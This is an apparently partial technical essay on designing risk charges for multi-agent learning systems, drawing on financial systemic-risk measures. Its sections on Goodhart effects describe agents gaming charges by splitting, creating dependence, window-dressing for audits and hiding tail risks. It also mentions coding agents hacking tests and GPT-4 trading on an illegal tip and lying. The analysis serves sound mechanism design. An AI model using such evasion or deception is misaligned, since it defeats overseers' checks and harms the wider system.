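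The reference term cancels, so the penalty moves one for one with system risk. Game theorists call this an exact potential game, meaning that one function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's own result whenever that player alone changes its action. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, proves this for any fixed reference action. The derivation doesn't depend on R being an average, so R can also be an expected shortfall. *Assessing Banks' Systemic Risk Contribution* (2015) proposes such a measure for banks, comparing the system's expected shortfall with and without each bank.

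Agents usually also have their own work to do. If an agent's private costs depend only on its own action, the game is still a potential game, and its potential is system risk plus all agents' private costs. If private rewards depend on what others do, as they do for traders competing for the same profit, the guarantee can fail.

In the three-agent worked example, suppose that C can make itself safe at a cost of 5. If it does, it never fails, nothing spreads to A and B, and the system's expected shortfall drops from 16 to 10. This reduction of 6 exceeds the cost, so C should do it.

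| Charge on C | Before | After | C saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| MES | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Shapley value | 3.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Difference penalty | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Only the difference penalty gives C enough reason to act. The measures differ even more if C can contain its failure but not prevent it, so that C still loses 4 but A and B lose nothing. System risk and C's difference penalty then both fall by 4.8, and C's Shapley value falls by 2.4. C's MES stays at 1.2, so MES gives C no incentive to contain the failure.

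### Getting stuck in a bad equilibrium

In a potential game with finitely many actions, agents that improve their results one at a time must eventually stop, because every improvement lowers the potential. They stop at a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can do better by changing only its own action. The combination of actions with the lowest potential is always an equilibrium. The 2017 paper *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?* notes that many learning rules for such games converge to it. But there can be other equilibria, and agents that improve one at a time can stop at one of those instead.

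A and B could also shield themselves from C's failure, at a cost of 2 for A and 1 for B. If both do, system risk is 11.2 and the costs are 3, for a total of 14.2. If C makes itself safe instead, system risk is 10 and the cost is 5, for a total of 15, so the shields are the better solution. But if C moves first, A and B have nothing left to shield against, and reversing its move would save C 5 but raise its penalty by 6. The agents therefore stay at 15. Löffler and Raupach point out that a regulator faces the same choice between making infectious banks less contagious and making vulnerable banks more resilient, and that the answer depends on what each costs.

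Moving all at once can be worse. Suppose nobody has acted and all three respond to that. C sees a saving of 6 for a cost of 5, A sees 3 for 2, and B sees 1.8 for 1, so they all act. In the next round, the shields guard against a failure that can no longer happen, and C's safety measure saves only C's own loss of 1.2 for a cost of 5. All three therefore drop their protection, and the cycle starts again.

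Small steps avoid this. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) proves that if all agents follow their own policy gradients at the same time, the result is the same as following the gradient of the potential. Getting within ε of an equilibrium takes at most on the order of 1/ε² steps with exact gradients and 1/ε⁶ steps with gradients estimated from samples, so halving ε in the sampled case multiplies the bound by 64. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents reach.

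A shared penalty equal to R has the same equilibria as the difference penalty because both change by the same amount when one agent changes its action. *When Smoothness is Not Enough*, a 2019 paper on reward design, uses this to show that the two have the same worst-case performance. The difference penalty is less noisy, but a designer worried about bad equilibria needs a different method.

### Why charges that add up can mislead

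The difference penalties in the example sum to 20.8, but system risk is 16. MES and Shapley shares do sum to system risk, but this weakens C's incentive to reduce it. When C makes itself safe, system risk falls by 6, so the shares must also fall by 6 in total, and any reduction in the other agents' shares leaves less for C. Under MES, A's share falls by 3 and B's by 1.8, which leaves 1.2 for C. Under the Shapley value, A's share falls by 1.5 and B's by 0.9, which leaves 3.6 for C.

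MES gives the right incentive for one decision, a bank's choice of whether to grow slightly. If a regulator charged each bank its MES per unit of size, the bank would pay for the true effect of slight growth on the system's expected shortfall, as long as growth left everyone's returns unchanged. MES also gives A and B the full benefit of shielding themselves, but it leaves out the damage that an agent does to others.

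Garrido-Merchán shows that the difference reward is just one of the terms that the Shapley value averages, the one in which everyone else is already present. The Shapley value also gives the wrong incentive, because its other terms describe smaller groups that don't exist. In two of the six orders of joining, for example, C comes first, so it has nobody to infect and adds only 1.2.

Penalising each agent by its Shapley value can lead it to choose the action that is worse for the system. Suppose agent 1 chooses between two data centres, and agent 2 always uses the first. Either agent alone does no harm there, but together they overload it and cause a loss of 10. If agent 1 uses the second, it causes a loss of 6. Its Shapley value is the average of the loss it adds without agent 2 and the loss it adds with agent 2, which is (0 + 10)/2 = 5 at the first data centre and (6 + 6)/2 = 6 at the second.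 Agent 1 therefore picks the first, and the system loses 10 instead of 6. A difference penalty that compares the system's loss with what it would be if agent 1 were absent is 10 at the first and 6 at the second, so agent 1 picks the second.

Reducing the difference penalties to the right total can leave an agent with too little incentive to become safe. Brunnermeier and Cheridito (2019), in *Measuring and allocating systemic risk*, find that marginal contributions typically add up to more than total risk, and reduce them in proportion to a measure of size that the current penalty doesn't affect, such as last year's corporate tax. With three agents of equal size, this takes 1.6 off each penalty and lowers C's from 6 to 4.4. If C makes itself safe, there is no excess and so no reduction. C therefore saves only 4.4, which is less than the 5 it would have to give up to become safe. The distortion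 should be small for an agent that gets only a small part of the total reduction.

A different rebate removes all the double counting in this example, which comes from C's damage to A (3) and C's damage to B (1.8). Each amount goes back to the agent not involved in that damage, so B gets 3 and A gets 1.8. The charges become 7.2 for A, 2.8 for B and 6 for C, which sum to 16, and no agent can influence its own rebate. This method requires that system risk can be written as a sum of parts, each of which leaves out at least one agent. A crash that depends on how many of the agents sell at once can't be split up this way.

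Adding up matters more when firms pay the charge than when agents learn from it. Firms might leave the market if the total bill is too high. In training, nobody has to collect a fixed sum, and an amount that an agent can't influence doesn't change which of its actions is best. Garrido-Merchán still considers adding up important when agents learn directly from the credits, because the excess is otherwise spread arbitrarily.

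*Compensation Design*, a 2026 paper, studies payments that must stay within a budget and work for any private costs of taking part. Under these conditions, a standard sharing rule based on the Shapley value may have no equilibrium in which everyone makes a definite choice. Bluhm and Krahnen (2014), in *Systemic Risk in an Interconnected Banking System with Endogenous Asset Markets*, model three banks with mutual loans and forced asset sales. They find that the capital a planner would require of each bank generally differs from the bank's Shapley-type contribution to systemic risk, and they conclude that risk charges and capital requirements are separate design problems.

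### When no single agent makes a difference

Ten agents sell the same asset, and three sellers are enough to cause a crash that costs the system 100. If any one agent had not sold, the other nine would still have caused the crash, so each agent's difference penalty is zero. Philosophers and lawyers call such an outcome overdetermined.

The Shapley value handles this better. Whatever order the agents join in, the third one sets off the crash. Each agent has a one in ten chance of being third, so each receives a penalty of 10. Garrido-Merchán works through the smallest case, in which any two of three agents are enough and each receives a third of the penalty.

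Suppose that selling earns each agent 5. Under the difference penalty, all ten keep selling because each earns 5 and pays nothing. Together they gain 50 and cost the system 100. Under the Shapley value, each seller pays 10 to earn 5, so some stop, and the charge rises for those who remain. Sellers keep dropping out until only two are left. There is then no crash, and a third seller would pay 33.

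*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, a 2026 paper, gives a formula that explains the zero. When the total value is the sum of the items' values, an agent's marginal contribution is the value of the items that it alone secures. Similarly, a difference penalty counts only the harm that would not have happened without the agent.

The potential game result still holds in this example. Ten sellers is another bad equilibrium, and two sellers is also an equilibrium. Which one the agents learn depends on where they start, because agents that are still experimenting sometimes hold back. An agent's sale causes the crash when exactly two of the other nine sell. If each sells half the time, the probability of this is 7%, so the expected penalty for selling is 7. That exceeds the gain of 5, and the agents learn to sell less. If each sells 60% of the time, the expected penalty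 is only 2.1 and they learn to sell more. At 90% it is about 0.0003, so the signal has almost disappeared by the time the agents behave alike, when it is most needed.

One remedy is to replace agents in groups. If all ten agents are copies of one model, the trainer can replace all ten actions at once, and the penalty for the shared policy is then the full 100. But the trainer must know in advance which agents tend to act together.

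### Pigouvian taxes and the reference action

A Pigouvian tax, an idea much older than machine learning, makes whoever causes an externality pay for the harm to others. Garrido-Merchán illustrates it with two roads. One always takes an hour, and the other takes x hours when a fraction x of all drivers uses it. Without a toll, all drivers choose the second road because it is never slower, so everyone takes an hour. If half of them used each road, the average would be 0.75 hours. A toll on the second road equivalent to x hours, the delay that one more driver causes the others, raises its total cost to 2x hours, and drivers then split evenly.

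The toll excludes the driver's own delay because the driver already suffers it. The difference penalties of 9, 5.8 and 6, however, include each agent's own losses. If the agents' rewards already count those losses, with the same weight on bad cases, the penalty should likewise cover only the harm to others. That harm is 0 for A, 0 for B and 4.8 for C. Adding the full difference penalty would count A's own losses twice and make A too cautious.

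In auction theory, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment charges each bidder for the loss its presence causes the other bidders. Garrido-Merchán describes it as a difference reward with absence as the reference action. The payment makes honest bidding the best choice because the subtracted term doesn't depend on the bidder's own bid.

Some levies are called Pigouvian but don't reward a bank for reducing the risk it imposes on others. Zlatić, Gabbi and Abraham (2014) propose in *Reduction of systemic risk by means of Pigouvian taxation* that banks pay into a rescue fund in proportion to their size. The fund can stop a chain of defaults, but a bank that becomes less contagious still pays the same. They mention a levy based on DebtRank as an alternative but prefer the proportional one, partly because it leaves less room for regulatory arbitrage.

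Even a well-designed charge needs revision. Brunnermeier and Cheridito think it is not feasible to model realistically how every kind of firm would respond, so they recommend introducing rules and expecting to adjust them once firms have reacted.

The choice of reference action changes the size of the difference penalty but not the agent's incentive, as long as the reference action is fixed. ΔCoVaR also subtracts a normal state from a distressed one, but the normal state is the firm's own median, which the firm can influence. The subtracted term therefore does not cancel when the firm compares its actions, and a bank can sometimes lower its ΔCoVaR by taking more risk.

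When a fixed default action is hard to choose, COMA's average over all possible actions can replace it, but only if the number of actions is finite, which rules out continuous actions such as steering angles. *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control* (Huang, 2026) instead draws the default at random from the agent's own past actions and uses a critic network to estimate the result. This method did better than several standard methods, including COMA, on simulated motorways with two to seven controlled cars.

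A default from the agent's own past is safe as long as each update treats it as given. But an agent that plans further ahead could learn that behaving recklessly now makes its later behaviour look better by comparison. A fixed default doesn't have this problem.

### Whole episodes and single steps

The analysis so far assumes that each agent acts once, but in most training tasks an agent acts many times in an episode. Computing a difference penalty at every step can then break the guarantee, because the agent's earlier actions affect the starting point for later comparisons.

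Suppose the reference action is to do nothing. An agent starts a small fire, which does no damage yet, and puts it out in the next step at a loss of 1. Doing nothing in that step would have led to a loss of 10. The penalty for the step is 1 − 10 = −9, so the agent receives a reward of 9 for putting out a fire that it started. If the trainer instead replaces the agent's behaviour in the whole episode with doing nothing, there is no fire in the comparison and the agent receives a penalty of 1. Leonardos and colleagues prove more generally that a game can be a potential game in every situation and still not be one as a whole.

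Tail risk adds a problem that exists even for a single agent. Consider an objective of minimising the expected shortfall of an episode's total loss at 10%. With a probability of 10% there is a shock, and otherwise nothing happens. After a shock the agent chooses between two responses:

- The steady response always loses 12.
- The risky response loses 5 with a probability of 90% and 35 with a probability of 10%.

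Before the episode starts, the worst 10% of cases are exactly the cases with a shock. The objective is therefore the average loss after a shock, which is 12 for the steady response and 8 for the risky one, so the risky response is better. But if the agent applies the same 10% rule again after a shock, it considers only the worst tenth of what can still follow, where the average loss is 12 for the steady response and 35 for the risky one. It therefore switches to the steady response, and the expected shortfall of the whole episode rises from 8 to 12. This problem is called time inconsistency, meaning that a plan that is best at the outset stops looking best later, although nothing unexpected has happened.

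The percentage has to change during the episode. After a shock it should be 100%, a plain average, and if there is no shock it should be 0%. A method from 2015 does this by including the current percentage in what the agent observes. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain why this method sometimes returns the wrong policy. It picks a worst case at every step, and when these don't fit together into one worst case for the whole episode, it makes the policy look safer than it is. Godbout and Durand also construct a task in which no single policy of this kind is best for every starting percentage, and advise training a separate policy for each level of risk that matters.

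Another approach uses the fact that expected shortfall at 10% equals a suitable threshold t plus ten times the average loss in excess of t. For the three agents, with t = 10, this is 10 + (5 × 6 + 3 × 10)/10 = 16. A trainer can hold t fixed for a while, penalizing the excess at the end of each episode, and then adjust t. The difference penalty also works with this approach. The trainer reruns the episodes with one agent on its reference behaviour and subtracts the excess in the rerun. The subtracted term still cancels as long as t is fixed.

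The drawback is that the right action now depends on how much has already been lost. Godbout and Durand note that tracking the running total makes the calculation impractically large for many methods. With several agents, the total is the loss of the whole system, which a single agent usually can't see. A simulator can supply it during training, but the agents may have to act without it afterwards.

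## Theory: lowering the measure without lowering the risk

An agent's charge depends on other inputs besides the system's risk. The difference penalty also depends on what would happen without the agent, ΔCoVaR also depends on the agent's own bad weeks, and SRISK also depends on its accounts. An agent that can influence one of these inputs can lower its charge without reducing the system's risk.

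Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In the more familiar version, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces this version to Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern in the 1990s. Adrian and Brunnermeier cite the law when they advise against making ΔCoVaR a target.

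Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

- Regressional: whoever picks the best score also picks up the errors in the score.
- Extremal: very high scores may lie in a region where the old link between score and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: the regulator's own intervention breaks the link.
- Adversarial: agents with other goals break it. The standard story is that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras.

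A learning agent can lower the measure without lowering the risk even if it has no intent to cheat, because training reinforces whatever raises the reward. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, a 2026 paper, applies the same categories to coding agents, for instance when they write tests that run every line of a program but check nothing.

Regressional Goodhart effects are unavoidable but can be mild. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that their severity depends heavily on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. If the gap follows a normal distribution, high scores overstate how good the result is, but there is little other harm. If very large gaps are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, pushing the score to its highest levels makes the result worse. Estimates of rare losses can be badly wrong, so this harmful case is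 a real concern for systemic-risk measures.

### Gaming and improvement

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes gaming a measure from improving what it measures. Its example is a company that screens programmers by their contributions to open-source software. Applicants respond by contributing more, which raises their scores. Their skill also rises if contributing makes people better programmers, but not if good programmers merely happen to contribute more, and the company sees the same data either way.

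Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that reward improvement is as hard as finding out which variables cause which others. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) notes that methods for separating gaming from improvement usually rely on knowledge that designers often lack. A trainer with a simulator can check whether system risk falls when an agent's charge falls, but only for the kinds of harm the simulator includes.

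A charge on a symptom of risk can still reduce that risk if changing the symptom alone is harder than reducing the risk itself. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, the rule depends only on a variable with no effect on the goal, but people find it easier to change that variable together with its cause than to change it alone. A charge on the correlation between a bank's share price and the market could reduce risk in the same way if holding safer assets were the cheapest way to lower the correlation.

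### Splitting into several agents

In the three-agent example, C now becomes two agents, C1 and C2. Each loses 2 when C would have lost 4, and either one's failure is enough to spread to A and B. Nothing has changed for the system, whose expected shortfall is still 16. But if C1 is absent, C2 still fails and the system still loses 18 in that state:

(5 × 16 + 3 × 18 + 2 × 10) / 10 = 15.4

C1's difference penalty is therefore 0.6, and so is C2's.

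| Charge on C | One agent | Two agents, combined |
|---|---|---|
| MES | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Shapley value | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Difference penalty | 6 | 1.2 |

The agent has made the outcome overdetermined, which also removes its incentive to become safe. In the earlier example, C could make itself safe for 5 and reduce its penalty by 6, but now the reduction is only 1.2. Making just one half safe is worse than doing nothing, because the other half then becomes the sole cause of the contagion and its penalty rises to 5.4.

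The Shapley value falls less. Contagion costs 4.8, and it takes a victim and at least one half of C to produce it. The victim completes this combination unless it joins before both halves, so it gets the blame in four of the six orders in which the three could join. A and B therefore bear 3.2 of the 4.8 and the two halves bear 1.6, in addition to their own losses of 1.2. With k parts, C's combined Shapley value is

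1.2 + 4.8 / (k + 1)

which for ten parts is about 1.6. The more C splits, the more its victims pay.

SRISK stays the same if each half takes half the debt and half the capital. DebtRank also stays the same in the example, where each half would owe half the loans. The combined ΔCoVaR doubles unless the regulator weights it by size.

Splitting can also raise a charge. If both halves must fail before anything spreads, C's combined Shapley value rises to 4.4. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies this case with payments in place of charges. Two suppliers provide training data that is useful only in combination, and each receives half the value. If one registers as two suppliers whose contributions are both essential, the value is divided into three equal shares and that supplier collects two. Burnat and Davidson prove that no scheme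 can pay every registered supplier its exact Shapley value and also be safe against all such splitting.

Whether splitting raises or lowers a player's share depends on the game and on the number of parts. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) finds that when members add less the more others are already present, a player that copies its resource and enters twice never receives less under the Shapley value. In a voting game from *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014), one player raises its share by a third by splitting in two but lowers it by splitting into five. An agent that can try both splitting and merging may well find whichever lowers its charge.

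The usual defence is to treat linked agents as one. If the trainer removes C1 and C2 together, system risk falls to 10 and the penalty is 6 again. Burnat and Davidson group data suppliers whose contributions are nearly identical and calculate Shapley values for the groups. In their tests on artificial data, suppliers who submitted copies under false names collected 1.74 times the honest payment without grouping and 0.96 times with it.

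However, similarity does not reveal a split into parts that have nothing in common. To detect one, the trainer needs evidence of who controls the parts, such as shared accounts or patterns of behaviour. If the trainer misses a link, the loophole remains. Linking unrelated agents by mistake penalises them for each other's actions, which brings back some of the noise of a shared reward.

Another option is to charge a fee for every additional agent, though honest newcomers would have to pay it too. Under the Shapley value, going from one part to two saves C 0.8, and a third part saves only another 0.4, so any fee above 0.8 would stop the splitting. Under the difference penalty, the fee would have to exceed 4.8.

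### Becoming indispensable

C can also lower its difference penalty by making its absence more costly. Say that A keeps a backup system for common shocks, and C offers to provide the backup instead. A accepts and scraps its own. As long as C is there, all losses are the same as before and system risk is 16. But without C, A would now lose 20 in a common shock instead of 8, and system risk without C rises from 10 to

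(5 × 28 + 2 × 10) / 10 = 16

C's penalty is 16 − 16 = 0, although C fails as often as before and does as much damage.

The difference penalty's guarantee requires that the agent's actions not affect the subtracted term. This condition holds if all agents act once and at the same time. Here A has reacted to C, so the comparison uses changed behavior from the other agents. The reference action is still to remove C, but its result is now 6 worse, so C's penalty falls by 6. C would therefore gain from arranging this dependence if doing so reduced its reward by less than 6. A has no reason to refuse, because its own difference penalty is 9 with or without the backup.

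C still has the right incentive to become safe, because doing so would lower system risk to 10 and change its penalty from 0 to −6, a gain of the full 6. Indispensability therefore does less damage to C's later decisions than splitting does. But C still profits from a dependence that will cause harm if C ever disappears. A penalty of zero is correct for deciding whether to switch C off today, but it is the wrong signal for training C.

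The Shapley value is vulnerable too, but the dependence that lowers C's share from 3.6 to 0.6 also raises A's from 7.5 to 10.5. MES, SRISK and ΔCoVaR do not change, since none of them is calculated by comparing the system with one that lacks C.

One defence is to compare the present system with the one that would have developed if C had never joined. In that system A would have kept its backup, so risk without C would be 10 and C's penalty would be 6. But the trainer would have to retrain the others without each agent in turn. With 100 agents, this means 100 extra training runs each time the reference needs updating. Using saved copies of the other agents from before C could influence them takes less computation. But these copies go out of date, and if A later takes more risk for reasons unrelated to C, C's penalty rises as well.

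### Good behaviour on the day

When a measure uses data from known dates, agents have an incentive to reduce their risk only around those dates. Banks do this around reporting dates, a practice called window dressing. SRISK and DebtRank are both vulnerable to it, since SRISK takes a firm's debt from published accounts and DebtRank uses a snapshot of loans. MES and ΔCoVaR are less vulnerable because they use daily or weekly share prices. In training, the difference penalty has the same weakness if the trainer calculates it only at set points in an episode.

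If a supervisor checks C on four of 250 trading days, C can suspend its risky business on those four days. Its measured penalty then falls from 6 to 0, but its true contribution to system risk, averaged over the year, falls by only about 0.1. If suspending the business for the full year would cost C 5, suspending it for four days costs 0.08.

Continuous measurement closes this gap. *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges arising from artificial intelligence* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) proposes direct links between the authorities' AI systems and those of financial firms. Authorities could then monitor the market in real time and ask a firm's system how it would react to a shock. The links would be expensive, and firms' systems could game their answers. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that private systems will produce the information that regulators request while optimising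 against the same requirements.

Randomised audits let the trainer check fewer runs. If the trainer audits one run in ten at random and multiplies the penalty by ten, C's expected penalty is still 6, and C can't tell which runs will be audited and behave well only in those. But the penalty is now 60 in audited runs and zero in the rest. This variation alone gives the penalty a standard deviation of 18, so C needs more runs to learn from it. A bank may also be unable to pay the larger penalty. In the SRISK example, C had capital of only 4, so it could not pay a fine of 60.

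### Risks that are invisible in calm periods

Agents can also hide risks that would cause losses only in crises missing from the data. Raupach and Löffler (2013), in *Robustness and informativeness of systemic risk measures*, point out that the measures are meant to capture extreme losses, but the data usually contain only milder ones, so researchers estimate the extreme losses from those. Danielsson (2001), in *The Emperor has no Clothes*, argues that such estimates give little guidance, because market data reflect people's behavior, which changes in a crisis.

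An agent can exploit this by swapping a visible risk for an invisible one. Take a trader who loses 1 on each of the market's worst 5% of days, and whose MES is therefore 1. The trader switches to selling insurance against a crash, which earns 0.1 a day and loses 200 on a crash day, and one day in 1,000 is a crash day. The true MES is now

(4.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 200) / 5 = 3.9

But 78% of 250-day trading years contain no crash. In those years, the measured MES is −0.1 and the trader's returns show no correlation with the market. The same swap also lowers SRISK and ΔCoVaR when they are estimated from a calm period, and it lowers a difference penalty if the simulator never produces a crash.

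Adrian and Brunnermeier use the term "volatility paradox" for the build-up of risk while markets are quiet. Their remedy, forward-ΔCoVaR, predicts a firm's future ΔCoVaR from characteristics such as its size, its debt and how much it uses short-term borrowing to fund long-term assets. They report that its value at the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of the ΔCoVaR during the financial crisis. But the prediction relies on past relationships, and a charge based on it would give firms a reason to act in ways that weaken those relationships too. Danielsson and Uthemann expect firms to use AI to find forms of borrowing, perhaps through derivatives, that have the same economic effect but aren't counted in the official ratio.

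A trainer can instead create crises and measure the agents in them. The agents would then learn to be safe in the crises the trainer thought of.

### Ratios and rankings

If a measure is a ratio, an agent can lower it by raising the denominator. Löffler and Raupach show that with normally distributed returns

ΔCoVaRᵢ = constant × covariance of i with the system / volatility of i

A bank that adds gambles unrelated to the rest of the market raises its own volatility considerably, but its covariance with the system hardly changes because the bank is only a small part of it. In one example with 50 equal banks, a bank with half the average exposure to market-wide risk raises the volatility of its bank-specific returns from 15% to 25% a year. Its ΔCoVaR drops by 30%, although the system has become slightly riskier. For a bank with average exposure that makes up a tenth of the system, extra noise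 continues to lower ΔCoVaR until the bank-specific volatility is 2.8 times the market-wide volatility.

The denominator of MES is the system's volatility, so this trick does not work there. But a large bank also influences that volatility, and the market beta has the system's variance as its denominator. In an example from Löffler and Raupach, a bank with three times the average exposure grows from almost nothing to 29% of the system. The system's volatility rises from 20.2% to 32.2%, and the bank's beta falls by a full point.

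Simple ratios have the same defect. An agent penalized for damage per transaction can halve its penalty by adding enough harmless transactions to double its total. The Federal Reserve has used a ratio of short-term funding to risk-weighted assets in its surcharge for the largest banks, and a bank can lower that ratio by adding assets.

Another weakness of relative scores is that they improve when others get worse. In the SRISK example, A accounts for 6.3 of the total of 9.5, or 66%. If B's SRISK doubled, A's share would fall to about 51% with no change at A. An agent could therefore improve its ranking by harming its neighbours. Löffler and Raupach find a milder version of this problem in all the measures they study, including MES and ΔCoVaR. When a very large bank with a lot of bank-specific risk increases its exposure to market-wide risk, its score rises, but its competitors' scores can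 rise by a greater percentage. In that case, a ranking would reward the bank for an increase in exposure that an absolute charge would penalise.

Absolute scales prevent both problems but have drawbacks. Multiplying beta by the system's volatility, for example, puts it on an absolute scale, but the result is practically the same as Exposure-ΔCoVaR, which measures how much a bank suffers in a crisis, not how much it contributes to one. Absolute scales also penalize large agents more simply for being large. They make each agent's signal noisier, because they don't cancel out shocks that hit everyone equally, as rankings do. And unlike rankings, they require someone to decide how heavily to penalize a unit of risk.

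### Do penalties work on AI?

All these schemes assume that the agent responds to the charge. Danielsson and Uthemann doubt this for AI, writing that rewards and punishments "are ineffective with AI systems". Danielsson's reason, given in *AI and financial stability* (2025), slides for a conference on banking supervision, is that an AI does not care about going to jail or losing its bonus.

Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) argue in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* that existing methods of supervision will not be adequate for banks that use AI. Regulators already find it hard to align a bank's interests with society's, and now the bank must also align its AI with its own interests. The AI also has more ways to act unobserved than an employee does.

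In training, a penalty changes the policy directly, whether or not the program cares about anything, so the claim that penalties are ineffective is wrong there. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves cite pricing programs that learned by trial and error to maximise profit and soon settled on prices as high as a cartel's. They also describe EURISKO, a 1980s program that won a naval wargame by sinking its own slowest ships to keep the fleet manoeuvrable. In both examples, the programs pursued their objectives very effectively, but the objectives left out things that mattered.

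The argument is stronger for a model that has finished training. A fine on a bank doesn't change the bank's trading model until the bank retrains it, gives it new instructions or replaces it. In Danielsson and Uthemann's main example, the model had finished training. Researchers told GPT-4 that insider trading was unacceptable and then gave it an illegal tip, and the model traded on the tip and lied about it. But the experiment doesn't show that penalties during training fail, because it tested a prohibition in the model's instructions.

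A trader can read about a rare but ruinous fine and behave accordingly, but an agent that learns only by trial and error has to receive a penalty before it can learn from it. If the trainer audits one run in 1,000 and multiplies the penalty by 1,000, the expected penalty is right, but most batches of 200 runs contain no audit and teach the agent that the risky behaviour carries no penalty. The trainer therefore has to audit often, which is easier in a simulator than in a bank.

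## Theory: safe agents in an unsafe system

An agent can respond to its charge as the designer intended, by making itself safer, and still put the system in more danger. *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* (Brunnermeier, Crocket et al., 2009) argues that bank regulation rested on a fallacy of composition, because regulators assumed that making each bank safe would make the system safe. A bank that sells an asset when its risk rises is being prudent, but if many banks do so at once, the price collapses and they all lose. Caution can also make agents more alike, so that they fail at the same time.

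### Two agents and two assets

*Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (Wagner, 2010) shows that diversification lowers each institution's probability of failure but makes systemic crises more likely. For example, suppose two independent assets each lose 20 with probability 2%, 10 with probability 8%, and otherwise nothing. Two agents invest the same amount, either all in one asset or half in each, and an agent fails if it loses 10 or more.

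An agent with a single asset fails whenever that asset loses value, which happens 10% of the time. An agent that splits its holdings bears half of each asset's loss, so it survives a loss of 10 on only one of them. It fails only if at least one asset loses 20 (3.96%) or both lose 10 (0.64%), for a total of 4.6%.

| Holdings | First agent fails | Second agent fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different assets | 10% | 10% | 1% |
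| First holds one asset, second splits | 10% | 4.6% | 2.8% |
| Both split | 4.6% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| Same single asset | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A penalty on individual failure leads both agents to split, because splitting more than halves an agent's own risk whatever the other agent does. They then have identical portfolios and always fail together. A penalty on joint failure reverses the incentive. If the other agent holds the first asset, holding the second gives a joint failure rate of 1%, compared with 2.8% for splitting. If the other agent splits, holding a single asset gives 2.8%, compared with 4.6% for splitting too.

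Which arrangement is better depends on the extra cost of a joint failure. Suppose each failure costs 1 and a joint failure costs an extra K. The expected cost is 0.2 + 0.01K with different assets and 0.092 + 0.046K if both split, so different assets are better once K exceeds 3. Wagner shows more generally that if a systemic crisis has costs beyond those of the individual failures, full diversification is no longer best, and the best degree of diversification may be arbitrarily low.

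### Which charges keep the agents apart

The difference penalty gives the right incentive here. With absence as the reference action, it equals the agent's own probability of failure plus K times the probability of joint failure. Splitting lowers the first term by 0.054 and raises the second by 0.018K, so it reduces the penalty only when K is below 3, the same threshold above which splitting is bad for the system. The Shapley value assigns each agent only half of the extra loss from joint failure, so splitting reduces an agent's share until K = 6. For K between 3 and 6, Shapley shares lead both agents to split, although holding different assets would be better for the system.

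MES has a more basic problem: it divides the expected shortfall of the agents' total loss among them. That total is the same whether the agents hold different assets or both split their holdings across the assets, because together they own the same amount of each asset either way. The next table uses the worst 5% of cases.

| Holdings | Expected shortfall of the total | MES of first agent | MES of second agent |
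|---|---|---|---|
| Different assets | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| First holds one asset, second splits | 22.2 | 14 | 8.2 |
| Both split | 20 | 10 | 10 |

If the agents start with different assets and the second one splits, its MES falls from 10 to 8.2, but the system's expected shortfall rises to 22.2. The first agent's MES rises to 14, and that agent can bring it back to 10 by splitting too. So a charge on MES leads both agents to the same portfolio, just as a penalty on individual failure does.

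A difference penalty on the expected shortfall of the total loss solves only half of this problem. Agents that hold different assets would keep them, because splitting their holdings would raise the penalty by 2.2. But if both agents already split, returning to a single asset would also raise the penalty by 2.2, so they would keep the portfolio that makes them fail together. To change that, the designer has to choose a measure of system risk that counts joint failures and doesn't just add up losses.

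### Settling on different assets

Even the right penalty does not determine which agent takes which asset. Suppose the agents are copies of one policy and cannot tell which copy they are. If each picks an asset at random, they pick the same one half the time, and the joint failure rate is the average of 10% and 1%, or 5.5%. This is worse than if each had split its money between the assets. Such copies do best if each splits 60% of the time and otherwise picks at random, which gives 3.9%.

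Agents with separate policies should find it easier to choose different assets than copies of one policy would. Once one agent happens to favour the first asset, the penalty pushes the other towards the second. With copies of one policy, the trainer can let them choose in turn, or include a different number in each copy's observations so that they can learn to behave differently.

Markets provide some of this incentive without a regulator. In Wagner's *Systemic liquidation risk and the diversity-diversification trade-off*, investors may have to sell their holdings at short notice, and selling costs more when others are selling too. They therefore choose different portfolios and give up some diversification. According to Wagner (2008), they collectively cover every possible allocation, and some hold completely undiversified portfolios. In equilibrium, all of these portfolios have the same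 payoff after the costs of selling. That could be a problem for agents that learn by trial and error, because an agent that drifts from its portfolio loses almost nothing at first and gets only a weak signal to return.

In *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011), Beale, Rand and colleagues find that two numbers explain most of the expected cost of multiple failures in their model systems: the banks' overall exposure to risk and the diversity of their holdings. A regulator can calculate both from the exposures of individual banks. Beale and colleagues suggest encouraging "a more diverse diversification", in which every bank spreads its risks but not all in the same way.

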